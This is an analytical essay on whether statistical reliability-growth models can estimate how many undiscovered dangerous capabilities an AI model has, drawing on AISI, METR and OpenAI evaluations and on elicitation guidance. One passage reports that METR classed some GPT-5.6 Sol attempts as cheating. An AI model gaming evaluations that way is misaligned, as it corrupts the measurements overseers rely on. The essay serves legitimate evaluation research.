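To fit a growth model to an AI model's capabilities, an evaluator needs a log of how much effort had been spent by the time of each discovery. In 2025 and 2026, evaluators published a good deal about what they found and some information about how much effort they spent, but little about when they made each discovery.

Without discovery times, an evaluator can't use the Goel–Okumoto model to estimate the total number of faults. If the evaluator reports only that there were four discoveries, the likelihood depends only on the expected number of discoveries by time T, a(1 − e^(−bT)). For any total a above four, some detection rate b makes that expected number exactly four, so totals of five and five million fit equally well.

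### What evaluators publish

One of the fuller records comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human about 20 hours. The model had ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt.

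AISI also plotted the number of completed steps against the tokens spent, with the best and worst attempts at each budget. This is close to a discovery curve, except that the total is known, because AISI wrote the list of 32 steps.

METR, a research non-profit, mostly publishes a single number, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used 170 tasks and allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt. The estimated horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR described this as an on-trend improvement and did not list newly shown capabilities. It also plotted the horizon against tokens and found that using more than 5 million per attempt raised it only modestly.

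According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each of the main tasks, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs could finish in a day, but broken infrastructure and manual checks extend the process to at least one or two weeks.

The clearest example of a handful of discoveries comes from OpenAI's tests of its model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, after evaluations over "the past few days", the company could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in further testing on an automated benchmark built from 20 recent flaws in V8, a browser's JavaScript engine, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built a working attack on a hardened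 browser and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

| Evaluation | Time spent testing | Effort reported | Newly shown | Progress plotted against effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Claude Mythos Preview | Not given | 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens | First completion of the 32-step attack | Yes, for the steps |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Typically one to two weeks or more | 170 tasks, up to 32 million tokens per attempt | None listed | Yes, for the time horizon |
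| OpenAI, Astra | A few days for the first tests, not given for the later ones | No total given | Two unknown flaws and two working attacks | No |

The number of discoveries in the last row depends on what counts as one discovery. Counting the two flaws and the two attacks gives four. The operating-system attack combined several new flaws, so counting every flaw gives more. If the capability is defined as "finds and exploits unknown flaws in hardened software", there is only one. Software testers have a similar problem when several failures share a cause, but they can usually tell which failures belong to the same fault by repairing it. Evaluators have no comparable way to tell where one capability ends and another begins.

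Developers often avoid the problem of estimating a total by comparing models' scores. Anthropic, for example, reported in summary that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber evaluations. Such comparisons show which model is stronger, but not how many distinct capabilities either has.

A score can depend heavily on how evaluators treat a few attempts. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it classed some attempts as cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives a horizon of 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. According to Tabbit (2026), a third-party summary, a third treatment gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is too high to be much use as a bound on the model's ability.

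### Capabilities that appeared later

Some capabilities of a fixed model become visible only with more effort or a different test. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on its shorter cyber tests, so that results stay comparable over the years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that under this limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI doesn't give the success rate on that task under the limit, so the model may already have been solving it some of the time.

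Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its public chart on 20 February 2026, is a clearer case. Seven weeks later, the research group Epoch AI published results from MirrorCode, a new benchmark in which a model must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* recounts that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch thought would take a human engineer weeks. METR's own tasks could not have revealed this, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. By June 2026, METR was citing MirrorCode as evidence that current agents can complete tasks of this length (METR, 2026).

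A later success does not always come from the same model. In AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview, the model failed to complete a second simulated attack. A newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. That rise could be luck. If two equally capable versions had nine successes between them, the newer one would have six or more about 18 per cent of the time. But the main difficulty for a growth model is that further training can add capabilities, so discoveries from two checkpoints do not belong in one log, even if both have the same product name.

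### How far the growth models' assumptions hold

A debugger removes a fault by repairing it, while a capability stays in the model after testers find it. This difference is harmless if testers count only first appearances, and it even helps, because they can see the same capability again. An evaluator who has run a task n times with K successes can work out how likely a smaller number of attempts, j, would have been to reveal the capability. Averaged over all orders in which the attempts could have come, the chance is

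1 − C(n − K, j)/C(n, j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j attempts from n. With three successes in ten, a single attempt would have revealed the capability 30 per cent of the time, two attempts 53 per cent and five attempts 92 per cent. Adding up these chances over all tasks gives an average discovery curve, even if nobody recorded when each success came.

But that curve can never rise above the number of tasks on the list, and evaluators already know which of those tasks a model has failed. They want to know how many capabilities lie outside the list, such as the one MirrorCode revealed, but attempts at listed tasks provide little information about that.

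The assumption that testing stays the same throughout is much harder to defend. For biological risks alone, the contents list of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes expert probing, trials that measure how much the model helps people, and automated tests. No natural unit of effort covers all three, and tokens are not a shared unit even for automated tests. METR warns against comparing token use between models, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used more tokens per action than others simply because of how METR had to connect to it.

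An invented example shows how much the unit matters. Suppose a two-week evaluation produces four discoveries, on days 2, 4, 9 and 12. In the second week, the team doubles its daily token use and its experts halve their daily hours.

| Unit of effort | Mean discovery time / T | Goel–Okumoto total |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.48 | 21 |
| Tokens | 0.40 | 6 |
| Expert hours | 0.56 | none |

All three units are reasonable, but the same four discoveries give an estimated total of 21 with one unit, 6 with another and no finite total with the third. At Tandem, Wood could compare the estimates from each unit with the number of faults customers later found. An evaluator of a new AI model has no such data to help choose a unit.

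Changing the scaffold can affect results as much as changing the amount of testing. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at less than one hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's usual scaffold. The task sets were not identical, but METR expected the comparison to be reasonable. An evaluator who switches to a better scaffold halfway through testing may therefore see a burst of discoveries unrelated to how many capabilities remain to be found.

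Discoveries also depend on one another. The growth models assume that any undiscovered item could turn up next, but a step in an attack can appear only after the steps before it. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed to complete an attack whose later stages tested whether it could attack industrial control systems. AISI pointed out that the checkpoint got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network, so the failure doesn't necessarily show that it was bad at the later stages.

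If each of the 32 steps in the other attack took about the same effort, a model would complete them at a constant rate until it reached the last one. The Goel–Okumoto fit gives a finite total only when the rate slows, so it would often give no finite total here, even though the list has exactly 32 items. Tasks may also depend on the same skill. If learning to use one tool lets a model complete ten tasks, the ten successes arrive together and provide about as much evidence as one.

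Capabilities also differ in how easy they are to find. In METR's tests on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks take humans a similar amount of time, but the model's chance of success ranges from near zero to near one. Six runs per task also provide little information about the tasks it always failed, because a model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each run will fail all six 53 per cent of the time.

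Testing also lasts only a few days or weeks. This would matter less if discoveries had clearly slowed by the end, but AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens and expected more beyond that. METR's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max do level off, but they cover only METR's own tasks and scaffold. AISI notes that recent models gain disproportionately from larger token budgets, so a limit that was ample for one model may be too low for the next.

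Discoveries can also stop because the evaluator has run out of tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit, and METR (2026) described its expanded task set as nearly saturated. A growth model fitted to such results would show a strong decline in the rate of new discoveries and estimate a total close to the number of tasks. The fit would be excellent and the interval narrow, but the estimate would reflect the size of the test rather than the AI model's capabilities.

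METR avoided a related mistake when it chose a curve for progress across model generations. It rejected a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, because growth in time horizons had shown no sign of slowing. It warned that fitting only the early part of such a curve can turn small differences in the data into "wildly different asymptotes".

### Records that would allow more

Evaluators could collect better data than they usually publish. The white paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2024) lists what OpenAI commonly asked outside testers to record for each finding. The list includes the prompt and the model's output, the category, the level of risk and notes on how the tester judged it, but not the hours or attempts that came before the finding. The paper also mentions that developers may publish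 selected examples that influenced decisions. Such a selection can help readers understand a risk, but it cannot serve as a discovery log because they don't know what the developer left out.

Catalogues of language-model errors have the same gap, although they draw on far more data. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) compares catalogues that sort about 10,000 to 300,000 failures into 8 to 20 named types. It suggests that the number of types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures. On its cautious figures, finding five more types would take about 15 times as many failures, and ten more about 220 times as many.

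Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge, however, that these are end-point counts and "not discovery curves". A single end point doesn't determine the shape of the curve. If 50,000 failures have revealed 17 types, a logarithmic curve through that point predicts about 18 types after 100,000 failures, while a square-root curve predicts 24. They describe the missing analysis, which is to draw smaller samples from the same failures and count the types in each. Anyone who still has the individual records could do this without new testing.

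Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) are more optimistic about growth models. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, they argue that engineers can apply the same Poisson and growth models to AI agents once suitable records exist. Engineers would define the event of interest in advance, such as an unsafe tool call or the reuse of outdated memory. They would log each event with the exposure, measured in task-hours or tool calls, and the version of the model, its tools and its memory. They would treat retraining or a policy change as a repair, and could compare the event rate before and after it.

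Pan and colleagues write that exposure "is rarely recorded, so counts are not rates". Their example is self-driving cars, whose makers had to report to California each time a test car left autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 such events and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo's cars had driven about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's about 98,000, so Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times Waymo's.

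The analysis also tests for a decline in the rate. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2 per cent a month, but the monthly counts varied twice as much as a Poisson model predicts. Widening the standard error to account for this made the fall indistinguishable from zero. Cruise's fall of about 7 per cent a month remained clear. An evaluator who had logged exposure could run the same check on capability discoveries.

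These methods estimate how often recurring failures happen, which is easier than estimating how many different capabilities a model has. Better logs would let evaluators measure the discovery rate and test fairly whether it is declining. They would not show how many capabilities are too rare to appear, and Pan and colleagues do not claim that they would. Their three worked examples cover self-driving cars, an image classifier and simulated sensor errors, and they note that the public data sets they use contain no suitable records for language-model agents.

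### How many theorems a model knows

The most direct attempt to estimate what language models can do but have not shown deals with something much simpler than carrying out a cyber-attack. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked how many mathematical theorems a model can name. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Give the model the same request many times. For theorems, they asked for 20 names, 30,000 times over, which yields up to 600,000 answers.
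2. Check each name against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and discard any that do not exist.
3. Merge different names for the same theorem.
4. Count how many theorems appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Use a smoothed version of the Good–Toulmin formula to forecast how many new theorems would appear in 100 times as many further answers, and add these to the number already seen.

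They tested nine models released between 2023 and early 2025. The table shows five of them, counting only results with "theorem" in the name.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

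ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but its estimated total was lower. Li and colleagues find this plausible because the newer model was trained on more text. They also checked their forecasts by using a half, a third or a quarter of the responses to predict how many new theorems the rest would contain. The predictions closely matched the actual numbers.

Those checks reach at most three times as far as the data, whereas the estimated totals reach 100 times as far. By Orlitsky and colleagues' result, reliable forecasts extend only to a multiple of log n, which is about 13 for 600,000 answers. Li and colleagues observed that their estimates stop growing at around 80 times the original data, which might suggest that the models had run out of theorems. But the smoothed formula levels off for any data. It uses only the counts of theorems seen up to k times, where k is 6, 8 or 10,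 and as the forecast extends further it approaches a fixed value. For k = 6 this is

6f1 − 15f2 + 20f3 − 15f4 + 6f5 − f6,

where f1, f2 and so on are the counts from step 4. This sum is finite even if the supply of theorems is endless. As with a fitted Goel–Okumoto curve, the levelling off comes from the formula.

Some of the published totals are also inconsistent with each other. Li and colleagues counted only mathematical results called theorems, then added lemmas, laws, formulas and other kinds. Similarly, they counted diseases that affect particular parts of the body, then all diseases. The wider count includes everything in the narrower one, so its true total cannot be smaller, but its estimated total is smaller in 3 of the 18 comparisons. For Mistral 7B, the estimates are 1,723 diseases of particular body parts and 1,276 diseases of all kinds. For Qwen2.5 7B, the forecasts are 95 unseen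 diseases of particular body parts and 0 unseen diseases of all kinds.

The totals also depend on how the researchers asked. Clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. The estimate therefore covers only what a model would name in response to one particular request.

Even with these weaknesses, the study had far better data than an expert evaluation could realistically collect. Its 30,000 requests were independent, the model and the prompt stayed fixed, and software could check and merge the answers. Giving a model 30,000 attempts at AISI's 32-step attack, with 100 million tokens each, could take 3 trillion tokens. When METR assessed AI companies' internal agents in early 2026, it used eight open-ended challenge tasks alongside its benchmarks. Eight tasks cannot produce the hundreds of repeat sightings that KnowSum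 uses to estimate what is missing.

More complex capabilities are also harder to count. Li and colleagues point out that naming a theorem is not the same as understanding it, and that even identifying which techniques a proof uses would be hard for software. They leave such cases as an open problem.

Expert testing also differs because experts change their approach as they learn what works. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) analyse a similar situation, in which an AI system retrains on its own verified discoveries and so keeps changing what it is likely to produce next. They show that the Good–Turing estimate then describes only the variety within the current batch of outputs. If 100 of 1,000 outputs appear only once, the estimated chance that the next output will be new to the batch is 10 per cent. But that output may be wrong, or the system may have found it in an earlier round,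 so the chance of a valid discovery that nobody has made before could be far below 10 per cent. After a change of approach, the old batch cannot be used to estimate that chance.

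## What a handful of capability discoveries can support

Suppose an evaluator has found five capabilities in a new AI model and wants to report how many remain. The results so far lead to this argument:

1. Testing has revealed only a few capabilities.
2. Their timing shows no clear decline in the discovery rate.
3. Without a clear decline, a growth model sets no upper limit on the total.
4. No information from outside the log supplies a limit.
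5. The evaluator therefore cannot defend any figure for the number that remain.

Defending a figure here means giving a range with a finite upper end, using a method that is right at least 95 per cent of the time. A best estimate is often available, but it can be nearly useless. In the five-fault example, it went from 7 to 185 within an hour.

### Ways the argument could fail

Automated elicitation can run thousands of attempts and could produce hundreds of discoveries rather than a handful. If 300 discoveries made up 39 per cent of the total, the log would show a clear decline in the rate of discovery about 80 per cent of the time, and the Goel–Okumoto estimate of the total would have a standard error of about 32 per cent. That estimate would be useful if the discoveries were independent and all capabilities were equally easy to find.

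Neither condition is likely to hold. If the 300 discoveries come in 30 groups of ten, with each group depending on a single skill, a constant rate will look like a clear decline about 30 per cent of the time rather than 5 per cent. The conclusion can hold even with a long log and a clear decline, because 300 easy discoveries provide almost no information about capabilities too rare to have appeared. Automation also works best where software can check the result, which excludes much of what experts test by hand.

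A clear decline in new discoveries can also occur because testers get tired, or because they run out of methods before they run out of capabilities. Suppose a model has 30 capabilities, but simple prompting can reveal only six of them, each with a 0.02 chance of being found per hour. After 200 hours of prompting, testers will probably have found all six. A typical log would show a clear decline, and testers would estimate a total of about six from it, even though 24 more remained hidden.

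The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. But even strong methods can miss a capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that fine-tuning a model on human demonstrations can fail if the model would do better with a strategy no human would use, and concludes that the effectiveness of elicitation is "a messy empirical question".

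An evaluator can test for exhausted methods by reserving some effort for a new team or technique. If the newcomers quickly find something, the decline in discoveries came at least partly from the old approach. If they find nothing in 100 hours, their discovery rate is below 0.03 per hour with 95 per cent confidence, which is modest evidence. Testers who become more skilful can cause the opposite error by hiding a real decline.

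It is harder to dispute that an upper limit requires a clear decline. Spreij's 95 per cent limits, for example, are finite only once the decline is clear. Lowering the confidence level helps little, because near the point where the limit becomes finite, its value depends strongly on the level chosen.

Outside information is the most promising way to answer the argument. Suppose evaluators found 8 capabilities in an earlier model before release, and a year of use brought the count to 20, so testing had found 40 per cent of them. If testing found the same share of the new model's capabilities, five discoveries imply a total of 12 or 13.

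But the 95 per cent interval for a share of 8 in 20 runs from about 19 to 64 per cent, so the new total could be anywhere from 8 to 26, even before allowing for chance in the five new discoveries. A year of use will have missed some capabilities, which makes the estimate too low. The new model may also respond differently to the same tests. Pan and colleagues warn that reliability evidence expires when the model, its data sources or its tools change. Borrowing a rate would still be worth trying if developers kept comparable records across several generations of models, because they could see how much it varies.

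Another objection is that the conclusion is correct but may not matter. If testers have found one capability dangerous enough to block release or require stronger safeguards, the decision doesn't depend on how many others there are. This is often true, and it is a good reason to report the severity of each discovery before any statistics.

The total matters more when none of the discoveries is dangerous. Suppose each remaining capability independently has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. At hour 120 of the five-fault example, the fit implies that about two capabilities remain, so the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 2 per cent. At hour 121, the fit implies that about 179 remain, and the chance rises to 83 per cent. A single harmless discovery could therefore reverse a release decision based on the fitted total.

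### Stopping times

The same instability affects plans for how long to test. Suppose testing is to end when the fitted discovery rate falls to 0.01 per hour. Setting the Goel–Okumoto rate, ab·e^(−bT), equal to 0.01 and taking logarithms gives the planned end:

T* = (1/b)·ln(ab/0.01).

This is the cost-based release rule, with its threshold set for testing that costs 100 dollars an hour and escaped faults that cost an extra 10,000 dollars each.

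| Hour of the fit | Fitted b, per hour | Initial rate ab, per hour | Planned end, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | none | 0.057 | never |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 0.056 | 719 |
| 120 | 0.0102 | 0.072 | 193 |
| 121 | 0.00027 | 0.050 | 5,920 |
| 140 | 0.0061 | 0.064 | 304 |

At hour 120, the testers expect to finish in about three days of continuous testing. An hour later, after one more discovery, they expect to need about eight months. The difference comes almost entirely from b.

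*Software Reliability Modeling and Release Time Determination* (Li, 2011) cites a finding from *A study of the sensitivity of software release time* (Xie and Hong, 1998) that the release time is generally less sensitive to errors in the total than to errors in the detection rate, b. The total appears only inside the logarithm in the formula, so for small errors b matters more if the initial rate is over e² (about 7.4) times the target rate.

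*Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2015) uses a fit that easily meets this condition. The fit comes from a command and control system, with a = 143 and b = 0.125 per hour of processor time. The target is a 95 per cent chance of an hour without failure, which means a rate of about 0.051 failures per hour. The fit reaches that rate after about 47 hours. Raising a by 10 per cent adds less than 2 per cent to this time, while lowering b by 10 per cent adds 9 per cent.

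In the five-fault example, the initial rate at hour 100 is only 5.6 times the target, so the total, a, affects the planned end slightly more than b does. But changing one parameter while holding the other fixed understates how far the planned end can move. A short log determines the product ab much better than either factor, so an estimate of b that is half the true value usually comes with an estimate of a that is about twice the true value. Halving b alone would move the planned end from 719 hours to 861, while halving b and doubling a would move it to 1,438.

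The log is consistent with much larger errors. At hour 100, fits with b fixed at 0.01 and 0.001 are nearly as good as the best fit, but they put the planned end of testing at 207 and 1,659 hours respectively. A constant rate also fits well, and under that model testing would never end. The 95 per cent interval for the planned end therefore has no upper limit.

Even an unbiased estimate of the release time is a poor target, because software released then has only a 50 per cent chance of meeting its reliability target, as *Risk-based software release policy under parameter uncertainty* (2011) points out. The paper proposes testing beyond the estimated time by some multiple of the estimate's standard error. If the estimate is 30 days with a standard error of 5, about 8 more days of testing reduces the risk of missing the target from 50 to 5 per cent. At hour 100 of the five-fault example, though,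 the large-sample formula, which isn't valid for so few discoveries, gives a standard error of about 4,300 hours for the planned end, so the same multiple would extend the plan from 719 hours to about 7,800.

For the first Tandem release, Li also calculated a 90 per cent interval for the release time, using a more complex model that allowed for changes in weekly effort. The interval ran from 39 to 103 weeks, whereas Tandem had tested for 20. Part of that width came from ranges of plus or minus 30 per cent that Li assumed for some parameters to illustrate the method. Still, the time to stop testing remained uncertain after a hundred discoveries.

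Xie (1991), in *On the Determination of Optimum Software Release Time*, recommended using an acceptable failure rate as the goal and deciding on release sequentially. Testers can refit as they go and stop when the estimated current rate reaches the target, rather than fixing an end date from one early fit. In the five-fault example, they would have stopped at about hour 144 without a sixth discovery, or at about hour 178 if the sixth came but nothing else followed. These times are much closer together than 193 and 5,920. But at hour 144 the decline in the rate would not yet have been clear, since a constant rate would produce a decline at least as strong about 10 per cent of the time.

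For AI models, it may be impractical to test for long enough to show that the discovery rate is below the threshold. If an hour of expert testing costs 1,000 dollars and missing a dangerous capability costs 10 million dollars, the cost rule sets the threshold at 0.0001 discoveries per hour. Even if testers discovered nothing, they would need 30,000 hours to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below it.

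### Fitting after a quiet spell

A sequential stopping rule tends to end testing after a stretch without discoveries, when the fitted model gives its lowest estimates of the total. This biases the estimate downward. The same bias arises whenever an evaluator looks at the discovery log before deciding when to fit the model.

Suppose discoveries arrive at a constant rate of 0.05 per hour, or one every 20 hours on average, from an endless supply. The evaluator waits until 40 hours have passed without a discovery and then fits the model. The chance of such a gap after any given discovery is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent, so one will eventually occur. On average, the 40-hour gap is complete about 128 hours after testing starts.

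The evaluator would have stopped at any earlier gap of 40 hours, so all the earlier gaps in the log are shorter than that and average about 14 hours instead of 20. The log then has several short gaps followed by a long one, which makes it look as if discoveries have slowed.

If five discoveries came before the quiet spell, fitting the Goel–Okumoto model to a log with average gaps gives an estimated total of about 6.4 and a current rate of about 0.02 per hour, even though the true supply is unlimited and the true rate is still 0.05 per hour. The chance of getting a finite total is about 96 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a fit at a fixed time.

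This can happen unintentionally, because evaluators naturally keep testing while discoveries are coming in and write the report when discoveries stop. A developer who wants an early release also has a reason to prefer a fit made then. Fitting just after a discovery creates the opposite bias, making the estimated total too high or infinite.

The simplest protection is to set the amount of testing effort in advance and fit the model when that amount is reached, regardless of any recent discoveries. A release deadline can also work if nobody moves it in response to the discoveries. If the evaluator also fits the model at planned earlier points, the report should include every fit so that readers can see how much the estimated total changed.

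### When guidance treats elicitation as sufficient

Current guidance mostly defines sufficient elicitation by effort and method. The most detailed requirements are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter appears in *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission says this chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

Developers who sign the code commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art. They must match what relevant misusers could get out of the model, and match the tools and scaffolding that ordinary users are likely to have. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough testing time for most risks and methods. It also requires adequate computing power and staff, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. It sets no discovery rate at which testing may stop.

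Matching what a misuser could find is easier than finding everything, because a misuser's effort is finite. The code describes, for the different purpose of protecting models from theft, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros on an operation. Over three months, ten people put in about 650 person-days of work. Ten evaluators put in 200 over the code's 20 business days. To cover such a group, the evaluators would have to forecast what another 450 person-days would reveal, which is 2.25 times the work they have already done.

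Extrapolation usually becomes unreliable beyond a doubling, and such a forecast goes further than that, but the ceiling on the discovery rate still applies. If the evaluators found five capabilities, the group of misusers would find at most about 24 more on average, with 95 per cent confidence. This assumes that the group's methods are no better than the evaluators', so the figure is a minimum safety margin for planning, not a guarantee.

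The number of attempts per task also affects how closely a test reflects what a determined misuser could do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation that eight developers reported for models available in late 2025. Anthropic reported results from five attempts on some virology tasks, OpenAI from 12 on some cyber tasks, and Google DeepMind from 10 to 50 on cyber tasks. The paper lists the number of attempts as "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

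If a model succeeds at a task 10 per cent of the time, five independent attempts have a 41 per cent chance of revealing the capability, 12 attempts have a 72 per cent chance and 50 attempts have a chance of over 99 per cent. Twelve failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Someone who made a hundred attempts with a 22 per cent success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

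Listing elicitation techniques does not show that they are sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers on whether they justify their elicitation as comprehensive enough to match threat actors. One developer received 50 per cent. It listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but gave no evidence that these were enough and did not link them to what threat actors might do.

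Guidelines from METR (2024) take a more useful approach, in which evaluators examine failures as well as successes. Evaluators start with basic elicitation, then look at why the model still fails and whether more elicitation would easily fix the problem. This gives them information that a discovery log leaves out. For example, a model that completes an attack except for a formatting error is much closer to a discovery than one that never finds a way in. METR based the guidelines on experience and had not yet used them in a full evaluation when it published them.

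The AI Security Institute's protocol similarly focuses on the quality of the work. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures, try every prompting technique that might improve performance, and report negative results. METR's later outline for company safety frameworks (2025), which draws partly on the EU code, adds open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and appropriate safety margins. Open-ended testing is particularly valuable here because it is the only part of this guidance aimed at capabilities nobody thought to list.

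None of these methods can yet show that a capability is absent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". It also notes that some developers have been unable to rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models.

### What an evaluator can report

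An evaluator who cannot defend a total can still report a good deal:

- **The log.** Each discovery needs a date in units of effort, a severity and the version of the model, along with the rule for deciding what counts as one capability.
- **The fit.** The report should state whether a finite estimate exists and who chose the moment of the fit, and when.
- **The whole interval.** If it has no upper end, the report should say so and not print only the best estimate.
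- **A short forecast.** This covers a stated amount of further testing of the same kind.
- **The methods.** Readers need the effort spent on each one, including those that found nothing, and the near misses.

Some of these details could help people misuse models. The EU code already requires developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. A developer could include the full log in that description and publish only the effort, the counts and the statistics.

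The table shows what three invented logs can support. Each log covers 100 hours of testing, a length fixed in advance. In the log with three discoveries, they come at hours 20, 45 and 70. In the log with ten, they come at the same times as in the earlier ten-fault log.

| | No discoveries | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto total | none | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| Jelinski–Moranda total | 0 | 3 | 10 |
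| Defensible range for the total | 0 or more | 3 or more | 10 or more |
| Forecast for the next 20 hours | none | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 95% ceiling on the average for those 20 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

With no discoveries, the evaluator can report only a ceiling:

> In 100 hours of testing with the methods listed, we found no capability of concern in this version of the model. In another 100 hours of the same testing, we would find at most three on average (95 per cent confidence). Other methods or much longer testing could reveal more, and we cannot say how many.

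The Jelinski–Moranda estimate of zero should stay out of this statement. It would be zero after one hour of testing as well.

Three discoveries make a fit possible, but the two models disagree about whether anything remains. The forecast is more useful than either total:

> We found three capabilities, at hours 20, 45 and 70 of a 100-hour test. The discovery rate shows no clear decline. There are at least three capabilities, but we can't put an upper limit on the total from our data. Another 20 hours of similar testing would have about a one in three chance of revealing a fourth. This forecast is uncertain, and the expected number of discoveries in those 20 hours could be as high as 1.6.

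With ten discoveries, the temptation to report a total is stronger. The Jelinski–Moranda likelihood interval for this log runs from 10 to 33, which looks like a usable answer. But with ten discoveries from an endless supply, that method wrongly sets a finite limit in 8 or 9 per cent of tests, more than a 95 per cent interval should allow. The Goel–Okumoto interval for the same log has no upper end. An evaluator who had not chosen between the methods in advance should report the more cautious result:

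> We found ten capabilities in 100 hours of testing, seven of them in the first 50. The discovery rate appears to be falling, but the evidence for a decline is just short of our threshold. Our best estimate of the total is 10 or 12, depending on the statistical model, but the data don't give a reliable upper limit. Another 20 hours of similar testing would have about a 40 per cent chance of revealing a new capability, and the expected number of new capabilities is at most 3.4 (95 per cent confidence).

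The ceilings in all three statements apply only if further testing is no more effective than the testing so far. If a better scaffold becomes available, the evaluator should start a new log.
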